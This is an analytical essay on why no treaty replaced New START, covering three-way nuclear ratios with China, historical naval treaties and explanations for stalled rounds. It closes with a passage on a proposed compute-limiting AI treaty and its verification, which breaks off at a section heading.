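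Accounts conflict over whether the United States and Russia informally agreed to keep observing the treaty's limits. American and Russian officials had been meeting in Abu Dhabi, alongside talks on Ukraine. On the day of the expiry, the news site Axios reported that they had discussed observing the limits for six more months while they negotiated, but that neither president had agreed. Liang records that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions and that American officials did not. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, called the result a handshake deal with no agreed definitions and no means of checking. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reports that American officials have since denied that any such agreement exists.

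These accounts fit together if the envoys discussed an understanding that their presidents never approved. The meeting's one firm result was an agreement between the two militaries to resume high-level contacts. Separately, Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did.

### Ukraine or China

The war in Ukraine is the better explanation for why no treaty replaced New START. The United States broke off talks because of the invasion, Russia tied its return to the treaty to American policy on Ukraine, and the two governments lost the four years in which they could have negotiated a replacement. But the war does not explain why they also let the treaty's numerical limits lapse. By September 2025, Putin was offering to keep those limits while the fighting continued, and he no longer asked the United States to abandon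 Ukraine first.

China's build-up helps explain the American response. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, above 400 in 2022 and above 600 in 2024, a rough tripling during New START's last years. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress warned that the United States would soon face two nuclear rivals with arsenals comparable to its own, and it recommended ways to enlarge the American force. The next year Pranay Vaddi, a Biden adviser, said the country might need more deployed warheads in the coming years. A government that thinks it may need more warheads has a reason not to promise to stay at 1,550 for another year.

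Yet China's growth is a weak reason to refuse a one-year delay, in which China might add a few dozen warheads. In January 2026 Trump told the *New York Times* that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said Washington wanted to be free to use its stored warheads, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, lent this some support the day after the treaty expired, when he pointed out that the United States had such a reserve and could use it if the president chose.

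On balance, the war in Ukraine did more damage to New START than China's nuclear buildup did. The war left Washington and Moscow with nothing to extend except an unverified promise, and China's buildup then made Washington less willing to give one.

### Talks about talks

DiNanno said the United States wanted a new agreement to cover every Russian nuclear weapon and address China's nuclear expansion. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied the same day that China would not take part "at this stage".

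In April another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that Washington had given Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Diplomats told the magazine *Arms Control Today* that they could not confirm a written proposal. In May Trump raised what he called "denuclearization" with Xi Jinping in Beijing and said the response was very positive (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). The Chinese foreign minister's account of the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

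By August Moscow had lost patience. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue with Washington and no point in offering further initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, roughly "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). When Xi visited the United States in September, Trump called for three-way talks, according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). On 28 September Peskov replied that talks between Washington and Moscow should have begun "yesterday", because expert negotiations on such a complex matter would take a long time.

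Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of the three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. They announced no limits and no negotiations on limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable, and that Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

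China has traditionally said that it will not discuss limits until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left this condition out. The omission could be a signal or merely the result of a shorter text, since the remarks also repeated China's familiar call for the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, December 2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, points out that the three countries have held a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results. He adds that no negotiations are under way in any format.

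Neither side is known to have added to its deployed forces since the treaty expired. DeCamp found no sign of extra warheads or launchers by late September. That evidence is fairly good for new missiles and silos, which satellites can see, but poor for warheads. Lewis and Stein expect that American submarines could leave port with more warheads than before without outsiders knowing. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen the missile tubes that the navy had disabled under New START, four on each submarine, with work permitted from March 2026.

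### The three arsenals

New START produced regular official figures for Russian and American forces, but outsiders now depend on estimates. The table's American figures come from *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the Russian ones from the Federation of American Scientists, and the Chinese ones from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

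| Early 2026 | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Of these, deployed | 1,770 | About 1,800 | Up to 34 |

The first two deployed totals exceed 1,550 mainly because the estimates include the bomber weapons that New START undercounted. Press reports often say the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 warheads each, a figure that includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

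China's future total is much less certain than its present one. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that total even by the end of that year, China would have to add 76 a year, and SIPRI's estimates imply that it added about 20 in 2025. Production can speed up again, and China has built three large silo fields that it could fill. But *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reaches even the current 620 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to those silos. It also notes that American intelligence predicted in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and that the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was only in the low 200s. An older Pentagon projection of 1,500 by 2035 has not appeared in the department's reports since 2022. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the present American stockpile.

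### Russian weapons the treaty missed

About 1,800 Russian warheads are for shorter-range weapons, which no treaty has ever limited. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) puts Russia's advantage over the United States in these weapons at about ten to one, and DiNanno called the gap an "intolerable disadvantage". In March 2026, however, the State Department reported no indication of a large-scale increase.

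Russia is also developing long-range weapons that New START's negotiators did not have to account for in 2010. In October 2025 it tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and claimed that it flew 14,000 kilometres. Kristensen and Korda think the missile is probably still years from deployment.

The Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry several nuclear or conventional warheads, is a more immediate problem, partly because an informal promise to respect "the limits" does not settle whether they cover it. Russia has fired the conventional version at Ukraine and in December 2025 showed the missile operating in Belarus. Russia calls it an intermediate-range missile, which New START did not limit, but Lewis complains that Putin treats it as intercontinental when that suits him. Lewis and Stein both consider the deployment in Belarus a violation of New START.

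Belarus may also hold Russian warheads. Its president claimed in December 2024 that dozens had arrived. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a storage site there appears nearly complete, but public images had not shown any warheads by January 2026.

### Why the numbers do not fit

Let *U*, *R* and *C* be the American, Russian and Chinese ceilings. Suppose Russia insists on at least as many weapons as the United States, and the United States on at least as many as its two rivals together:

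*R* ≥ *U*  and  *U* ≥ *R* + *C*

Since *R* is at least *U*, the second condition requires *U* to be at least *U* + *C*, which is possible only if *C* is zero. As long as China has any weapons, no level of armament, high or low, can meet both conditions.

Without an agreement, the same two demands would drive an arms race. The United States would need 5,020 warheads to match the present Russian and Chinese stockpiles combined, 1,320 more than it has. Russia would then build up to 5,020, and the United States would need 5,640. Each further cycle would add another 620, the size of China's stockpile, or more if China's arsenal was also growing. Russia also demands that Britain and France be included. If it wanted to match all three Western arsenals together, each cycle would add about another 500 warheads, the number Britain and France have between them.

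Neither government has formally adopted these demands in so strict a form, and the United States now accepts a stockpile equal to 74 per cent of the Russian and Chinese stockpiles combined. The useful question is how far below 100 per cent it would agree to go. The table assumes equal American and Russian ceilings and shows the American total as a share of the combined Russian and Chinese total.

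| US and Russian ceiling (each) | China at 620 | China at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 86% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 76% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 50% |

Deep cuts by two powers make a third power's arsenal matter more, even if it doesn't grow. This was the logic behind Lavrov's demand in 2013 that reductions include every nuclear state.

The result also depends on the counting rule. New START limited deployed warheads, and China stores nearly all of its warheads away from its missiles. Under a ceiling of 1,550 each, the United States would have 98 per cent as many deployed warheads as Russia and China combined. A three-way treaty would therefore look almost evenly balanced, but China could upset that balance by moving warheads out of storage, so the United States would probably want to count stored warheads too. China would then have to reveal how many warheads it has, which it has never done.

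Whether the United States needs to match both rivals depends on what its weapons are for. A force meant for retaliation has to survive an attack and then do unacceptable damage. The same submarines can deter both Moscow and Beijing, unless the two attack together or one waits until a war with the other has used up the American force. A force meant to destroy the enemy's missiles before launch has to grow with the number of targets. If each silo takes two warheads, every 100 new Chinese silos add 200 warheads to the American requirement, whether or not the silos hold missiles. American officials who say that China's buildup requires more warheads mostly assume a purpose closer to the second.

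### China's reasons

China objects that its arsenal is not in the same class as those of the two largest powers, which it says have a "special and primary" responsibility to cut first. On the day New START expired, a foreign ministry spokesman repeated that China would stay out of disarmament talks for the time being. China is right about the difference in size. Even if it passes 1,000 warheads, it will still have only about a quarter as many as either of the other two has now, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*.

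China's leaders are less convincing when they deny that they are racing. The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* quotes Beijing's claim that it will never compete with anyone over numbers of weapons. Chinese officials have called the Pentagon's reports exaggerated, but they have barely acknowledged the silo fields, which are visible in commercial satellite images.

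China, like Russia, has also set conditions for talks that have little to do with warheads. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023. China then declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, and its foreign ministry said Washington would have to respect China's "core interests" before talks could resume.

Secrecy is probably another reason, though Chinese officials do not put it this way. A country with 620 warheads has more to lose from inspections than one with 4,400, because a rival that learned where the warheads were would have fewer to destroy. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument about the danger of openness. Their argument also suggests that China may become more open to inspection as its force grows and becomes harder to destroy, but by then it would have less reason to accept a low ceiling.

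### Ways out

Kimball proposes that China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to load more warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. Washington and Moscow would meanwhile negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze avoids any argument over ratios, as SALT I did in 1972, but it would stop China partway through a build-up while leaving the United States and Russia with six or seven times as many warheads. SALT I dealt with that difficulty by letting both sides finish the silos they had begun, but China could use such a concession to fill its new silo fields.

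Unequal ceilings would better reflect the differences in stockpiles. A ratio of about 6:6:1 for the United States, Russia and China would fit the American and Chinese stockpiles today and require Russia to cut 700 warheads. Trump has said that the Chinese suggested they would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If he reported this correctly and meant the stockpile, the United States would keep 1,700 warheads, almost three times China's 620 but far fewer than Russia's 4,400. The United States could hardly accept this unless Russia gave up about 2,700, so a deal with China would also depend on Russia agreeing to cuts.

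Separate agreements would avoid publicly ranking the three powers. The United States and Russia could keep equal ceilings, while the United States and China could begin with something smaller, such as advance notice of missile tests. China gave the United States such notice for one long-range test in September 2024. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) supports talks with each country separately. But both treaties would cover the same American arsenal, so Washington would want a right to exceed its ceiling with Russia if China's arsenal passed an agreed size, much like the escape clause in the 1930 naval treaty. Russia would then claim a matching increase.

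Verification might be easier if the parties limited launchers. The Federation of American Scientists describes a plan by one of its researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton for "cooperative technical means", in which states would use satellites to count one another's missiles and bombers without sending inspectors. China already has more land-based intercontinental launchers than either rival, by SIPRI's estimate, so it could accept an equal ceiling on those. But the plan, like SALT I, would not count warheads.

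The Federation also asks what the United States would offer China in return for accepting limits. It suggests giving up parts of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, which would include weapons in space. That would resemble the bargain of 1921, when Japan accepted fewer battleships in exchange for a freeze on American bases.

### The comparison with 1922

Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, ask why three rival powers could agree on naval limits a century ago but cannot agree on nuclear limits now. They attribute the earlier success to pressure on politicians in all three countries to save money, and to British and Japanese leaders' belief that the United States would win a race. Shortly before the Washington conference, President Harding privately told a journalist that America would build warships if the others refused a deal. Maurer and Maurer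 argue that the system failed in the 1930s when Japan's naval leaders decided that the Americans no longer had the will to use their industrial strength.

They find neither condition today. China has no free press or opposition to question the cost of its build-up, and neither China nor Russia seems to fear the consequences of refusing arms control. They conclude that the United States should modernise its nuclear and conventional forces first and expect arms control later. They also see the war in Ukraine as a barrier to any major agreement with Russia.

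Their forecast has held up well. China let the 2023 talks lapse, and three years later there are still no negotiations. Their remedy is harder to accept. The United States already has six times as many warheads as China, and this has not persuaded China to negotiate. The Federation of American Scientists expects larger American and Russian arsenals to harden China's position. A threat to outbuild everyone also requires a working production line. In 1921 Hughes had fifteen capital ships under construction. The new American land-based missile, the Sentinel, is now at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost, and the navy's new missile submarine is some 17 months late. Loading stored warheads would be quicker, but China has known about that reserve all along.

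Hughes also offered to scrap his advantage, a point that tends to be understated in the comparison. The nearest equivalent now would be an American offer of deep cuts in return for a Chinese halt.

Maurer and Maurer also think China wants near-parity with the United States. If so, no unequal ceiling will hold for long, as Japan's demand for equality in 1934 showed. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that China's present expansion will produce parity, but they assess warheads and silos, and China's leaders may want more than they are building now.

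The naval powers faced the same three-party problem and were able to agree on limits because none of them insisted on matching the other two combined. The United States accepted 525,000 tons of capital ships against 840,000 for Britain and Japan together, or 62.5 per cent of their total. It could do so partly because the Four-Power Treaty ended the alliance between Britain and Japan, which made a war against both much less likely. Russia and China have grown closer in recent years, which pushes American planners towards matching both. But Baev (2026) argues that their cooperation on nuclear deterrence has strict limits, and that China has kept its distance from Putin's aim of complete victory in Ukraine. If he is right, the United States could safely accept a smaller arsenal, relative to Russia's and China's combined, than its planners now assume.

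## Explanations for stalled rounds, tested against the record

Hostility among the United States, Russia and China is an obvious reason why no treaty has replaced New START, but it cannot explain every stalled round. The United States, Britain and Japan were on fairly good terms when they failed to agree at Geneva in 1927. There are four other explanations, and each implies something different about which rounds should have succeeded.

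### Treaties as a record of politics

In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray gave a blunt version of the political explanation. He argued that arms control had never worked and never could, because the more states want to fight one another, the less they want to limit their weapons. Sibylle Bauer sums up his "arms control paradox" as the claim that states can agree to arms control only when they don't need it. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, adds that Americans keep trying because they wrongly assume their opponents share their goals.

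On this view, a treaty mostly records what governments have already decided. Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons* (2022) finds this pattern in 1922. Three years earlier, the British government had told its armed forces to budget as if there would be no great war for ten years. Kato Tomosaburo said he wanted to scrap Japan's eight-eight fleet when he got the chance. Costlow reads the INF Treaty the same way, because Reagan's approach changed little between 1983 and 1987 while the Soviet leadership changed a great deal.

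This evidence shows that governments were willing to stop building, but not that they would have stopped without a treaty. A government may want to stop but refuse to do so unless its rivals stop too. Japan was still building capital ships when Hughes made his offer, and Kato could hardly have cancelled them while American shipyards kept working.

An early mathematical model puts the political argument more exactly. As James Fearon explains in a paper on arming, Lewis Richardson assumed in 1919 that states build in response to their rival's arms and slow down as their own people resist the cost. In its usual form, the model is:

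*dx*/*dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

Here *x* is one side's arms and *y* the other's, *k* is how strongly a government reacts to its rival, *a* is the public's resistance to spending, and *g* is grievance. If both sides have the same *k*, *a* and *g*, and *a* is larger than *k*, their arms settle at *g*/(*a* − *k*). If *k* is 0.1, *a* is 0.2 and *g* is 100, each side ends up with 1,000 weapons. Suppose a treaty halves both arsenals to 500 and then expires. Each side adds about 50 in the next year, and both climb back towards 1,000. If better relations had halved *g* instead, both arsenals would have settled at 500 without any treaty.

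The model's weakness is that it assumes states react automatically, so a treaty cannot change how they see each other. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* gives the main reply to Gray, that restraint and political relations can improve each other.

### When the cheap cuts run out

Governments may begin by giving up weapons they no longer want or cannot afford. Once those are gone, each further cut removes weapons they value, and they are more tempted to cheat.

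Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, explain why a good record of compliance can hide this problem. They compare treaties to school orchestras, which can rehearse little and still make few mistakes if they play only easy pieces. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their hypothetical example, two countries have tariffs of 100 per cent, and the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the deal.

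The numbers apply only to that example, but the authors think the same logic holds for arms. They judge the SALT agreements shallow and calculate that SALT II would have let nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. The INF Treaty and START I look much deeper. But the Soviet system that might have kept building the weapons was collapsing, so it is hard to say what the treaties changed.

They also regard the Washington treaty as the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most violations. Some of their evidence for the violations is sound, such as the overweight cruisers, but they also count the battleship *Yamato* as a violation, though Japan began building it in 1937, after the limits had expired.

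If rivals can agree only to cut weapons they can easily spare, each round should be harder than the last. The nuclear series fits this only in part. START II failed largely because it would have made Russia destroy its best missiles, but SORT and New START then set lower limits, because Russia's forces were shrinking anyway. Later rounds can therefore become easier as weapons age.

### Old shares and new ambitions

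A ratio suits the governments that negotiate it, but their successors may want more. In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) studied thirteen competitions between pairs of states since 1840 and found that the challenger aimed at parity or superiority in nine races out of ten, because a smaller gain was seldom worth the cost.

Huntington thought that unequal naval strength could be stable. For almost a century before the 1840s, France kept a navy about two thirds the size of Britain's without an arms race. He argued that Japan rejected its ratio in 1934 because the groups that had taken control there found it unacceptable. That matches what happened in Tokyo after the officers who supported the treaties lost their posts.

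A state's decline can also stall a round. Huntington observed that the cost of an arms race ends it only if both sides feel the burden about equally. Argentina and Chile had both exhausted their finances by 1902, when they agreed to limit their navies and settle their border by arbitration. But when Russia proposed a freeze on military budgets at the Hague conference of 1899, a German delegate replied that his people were growing richer every year. Russia met a similar response in 2000, when it wanted a warhead limit it could afford and the United States felt no pressure to accept one.

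### Competition outside the limits

According to Huntington, arms agreements seldom disarm anyone and instead close off one area of competition and move the effort into others. Costlow cites the heavy cruisers that Japan's navy built as substitutes for battleships, and argues that New START may likewise have pushed Russia towards shorter-range weapons.

The cruisers are a good example because Japan had reached its limit on capital ships. The Russian example is weaker. Russia was well below New START's ceiling on long-range missiles and bombers, so the treaty was not forcing it to turn to weapons outside the limits.

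Huntington thought that diverting an arms race from numbers to new technology could be useful. He argued that in a race of numbers the richer side builds a lead its rival cannot close, while in a race of technology each invention restarts the contest, so the two sides tend to stay roughly equal. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and a hydrogen bomb only ten months after. He therefore favoured limiting numbers and leaving technology unrestricted.

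Multiple-warhead missiles exposed a flaw in this advice because the new technology increased the number of warheads. By the next round, each side had invested heavily in weapons the limits did not cover, and negotiators had to deal with more kinds of weapon at once. Huntington himself thought agreements were easier to reach when they covered a narrow range of arms.

### Opponents at home

Every concession gives domestic critics a grievance. Kato Kanji's supporters still resented the 1922 Washington treaty when they fought the London treaty, and Senator Jackson used SALT I's unequal totals to set conditions for its successor. Russia's Duma delayed ratification of START II for five years. If opposition always grew this way, each treaty would be harder to ratify than the last.

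This happened in Japan, but American opposition rose and fell. Congress approved SALT I, never voted on SALT II and later approved START I, START II and New START. Voters and politicians can also push governments towards a treaty. Maurer and Maurer say Senator William Borah, who led the campaign in Congress for a naval conference, forced President Harding to call one in 1921. They add that Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 per cent that year, while newspaper owners attacked spending on warships.

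Costlow argues that hopes for further treaties made Congress reluctant to pay for ships that the next conference might scrap. If he is right, a treaty strengthens opponents of military spending in one country while it angers supporters of military spending in another, and the first country falls behind.

### The rounds compared

The table applies the five explanations to the two series, plus the INF Treaty and the American offer of 2013. "Yes" means the obstacle was serious, and "partly" means it was weaker or negotiators found a way around it.

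| Round | Hostile relations | Few cheap cuts | A party rejected its share | Rivalry in unlimited weapons | Powerful opponents at home | Limits tightened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Geneva, 1927 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| London, 1930 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| London, 1935–36 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No, on totals |
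| SALT I, 1972 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, by a freeze |
| SALT II, 1979 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Only on paper |
| INF, 1987 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| START I, 1991 | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| START II, 1993 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only on paper |
| START III, 1997–2000 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| SORT, 2002 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, loosely |
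| New START, 2010 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Offer of 2013 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| After New START, 2021–26 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |

Seven of the fourteen rounds tightened limits. None of these successes had more than two serious obstacles, while five of the seven failures had at least three. Hostile relations were a serious obstacle in three failures and in no success, which partly supports Gray. But the Geneva round failed even though the governments were friendly, and the other three failures came when relations were cool or mixed.

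Rivalry in weapons not covered by existing limits was a serious obstacle in six failures, but also in three successes. Negotiators can agree despite this if they leave those weapons out of the treaty, as in SALT I, or limit them too, as in 1930. Cuts that required little sacrifice were available in 2000 and 2013, but neither attempt produced a treaty.

The table overstates how well powerful opponents at home explain stalled rounds. They appear in five failures and no success, apparently the best result for any explanation, but the easiest way to tell whether opponents were powerful is to see whether they won. Kato Kanji, for example, would have counted as powerful in 1930 if Hamaguchi had given way.

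### Rounds that went against expectations

SALT I fits Gray's explanation poorly. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) places it in a period of détente, or relaxed tension, but the rivalry was still intense. Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours less than three weeks before he signed the agreement in Moscow. The two sides could agree because the five-year freeze required little of either and did not restrict putting multiple warheads on a missile. This fits the idea that shallow agreements are easier to reach, and it suggests that hostile states can agree when the terms are modest enough.

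The deep cuts of 1987–91 are harder to explain away. Egel and Vaynman count the INF Treaty as a product of tense relations, whereas Costlow attributes it to a political thaw. The dates support Egel and Vaynman on how the process began, because Gorbachev dropped his linked demands only three months after the United States broke the SALT II ceiling, but relations improved as the treaty took shape. The United States also negotiated while accusing Moscow of violating earlier agreements. The two sides did not settle one of these disputes, over a radar at Krasnoyarsk that breached the ABM Treaty, until 1989.

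If Gray's supporters cited only the signing of the treaty as evidence that relations were better than they seemed, no treaty could ever count against the theory.

SORT is the case that best supports Gray. Bush and Putin were on good terms, both planned to cut their forces anyway, and they saw no need for the new treaty to have its own inspections. But they did not rely on trust alone, because START I's inspections continued until 2009.

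The comparison between Geneva and London is the most useful, because the same three powers negotiated over the same cruisers three years apart. Fanning made this comparison the focus of his book, which covers politicians, navies and pressure groups in all three countries.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states must first agree on terms and then enforce them. Scholars had mostly studied enforcement, and had concluded that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon shows that the same expectation can make states bargain harder, because they will benefit from better terms for longer.

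In one version of Fearon's model, each side would rather accept the worse terms than have no deal, but holds out hoping the other will give way first. Let *c* be what a side loses each year by holding out instead of accepting the worse terms, *d* the extra yearly value of the better terms, and *r* the rate at which leaders discount the future. Each side gives way at a yearly rate of *rc*/*d*. Fearon's example sets *c* at 5, *d* at 1 and *r* at 10 per cent, which gives a 63 per cent chance of agreement within a year. If leaders cared more about the future, with a discount rate of only 2 per cent, the chance would fall to 18 per cent.

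Britain had more to lose by holding out once Congress had approved more heavy cruisers, and its new government wanted fewer ships, so it could compromise more easily. The stock-market crash cannot have been decisive for the two largest navies, because they had settled most of their differences by September 1929, a month earlier.

The treaty's short term mattered more to Japan, whose share of heavy cruisers would not fall to 60 per cent until after the treaty expired. In 1972 the United States similarly accepted unequal launcher totals for five years, then insisted on equality in the longer treaty that followed. A short term makes an unfavourable share easier to accept, but the parties soon have to bargain over it again.

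Fearon's model also explains why a state might refuse a deal that would save it money. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He accepted the cost of the race because he expected the Soviets to yield first.

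### What fourteen rounds can show

The fourteen rounds in the table come from only two long relationships, and each round affected the next. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, more than twice the number of rounds. Fearon warns that studying a few cases is unlikely to reveal the effect of one factor when several others also matter. The naval and nuclear series also differ greatly, since a country could lose a battleship in a war and survive, while a large nuclear exchange might leave neither side with anything to win.

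A list of negotiations also leaves out rivals who never negotiated. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) includes such a case, comparing the Soviet-American nuclear race with a nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France, in which the two governments held no arms talks. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) compared negotiation with unilateral restraint and with tacit bargaining, in which each side signals through its own arms building. They also considered how poor intelligence, bluffing and weak control over one's own forces could spoil each method. Fearon cites their work among studies in which talks failed more over terms than over fear of cheating. But they drew their examples from races that did not end in war, so the worst failures are missing.

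The Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987 and added an outcome for each arms race on his list. Five ended in war after about five years on average, three ended in arms agreements after about eleven, and four petered out after about twenty. The last, between the United States and the Soviet Union, was still going on. Huntington concluded that long races were less dangerous, but the pattern is partly automatic, because a race that leads to war in its third year cannot become a long one. One of the three agreements also settled less than the list implies, since the United States and Japan stopped racing in 1922, started again in 1934 and were at war by the end of 1941.

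A few cases can still rule out simple explanations. Geneva failed despite friendly relations, and the efforts of 2000 and 2013 failed despite spare weapons, so neither condition is enough to secure an agreement. Russia's demands did not grow during the START II dispute, so a rising power cannot be the cause of every failure.

Ambition and political hostility explain the end of each series better than they explain the stalls along the way. Japan left the naval treaties after seizing Manchuria, and Russia suspended New START after invading Ukraine. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was an exception. It stopped the ratification of SALT II, but the two governments kept many of the treaty's limits and signed deeper cuts within a decade, after the Soviet leadership had changed.

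### Whether a lapsed treaty has failed

Huntington called an arms agreement successful if it lasted at least five years. The Washington treaty was in force for more than thirteen years, and START I and New START for fifteen each, so all three meet this standard. But the standard is too generous, because SALT I also meets it even though both sides added thousands of warheads while it was in force.

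A better test depends on what the treaties were for. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) notes that people who disagree about policy often make different assumptions about that purpose. It quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that a treaty meant to prevent war needs a theory of what causes war. Egel and Vaynman use Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's classic definition, in which arms control aims to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for.

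The Washington treaty clearly saved money, but whether it made war less likely is disputed. Costlow argues that it helped bring on war because Britain and the United States rearmed too slowly once Japan had turned against the system. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 supports part of his case. It warned that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn and that waiting would make war harder. But for much of the treaty's life, the United States chose to build less than it was allowed. Japan could also have started its new battleships years earlier without the treaty.

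Some benefits of arms limits lasted after the limits ended. Hall concludes that the naval treaties let Britain give up its supremacy to the United States under the name of parity, with little friction and hardly any public recognition. Britain and the United States had quarrelled bitterly over cruisers in 1927, but they were allies by the end of 1941. The United States and Russia did not rebuild what they had destroyed under START I when it expired in 2009.

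A treaty can therefore do its job and still fail as a step towards lower numbers, as the London treaty of 1930 did.

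## What a falling ceiling on AI training would ask of rivals

No treaty in force limits the computing power that a developer may use to train an AI model. The most detailed proposal for one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It contains fifteen draft treaty articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until people know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

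### The draft agreement

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of a model made before the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The main ceiling is below what developers were already using in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using them, partly because developers had published many of them for download and nobody could recall the copies. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop anyone from improving the old models much.

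To get approval for a medium-sized run, a government would give the treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, supervised access to all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve in writing. They could approve only techniques on an agreed list.

The head of the inspectorate could change a threshold at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could stop the ceiling from falling or rising.

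Compliance would depend mainly on knowing where the chips are. The draft measures them against the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters and would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

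A government could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in each country, compared with 18 under New START. But a challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so Washington or Beijing could block an inspection of its own sites. To make up for this, the draft relies on each country's intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, whom other governments would offer asylum.

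*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblowing, national intelligence and interviews with staff. These could start with little preparation, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the hardware for the first three.

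Baker and colleagues also limited their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, so even the draft's opening ceiling is below the scale for which Baker and colleagues designed their methods.

### Why the ceiling would have to fall

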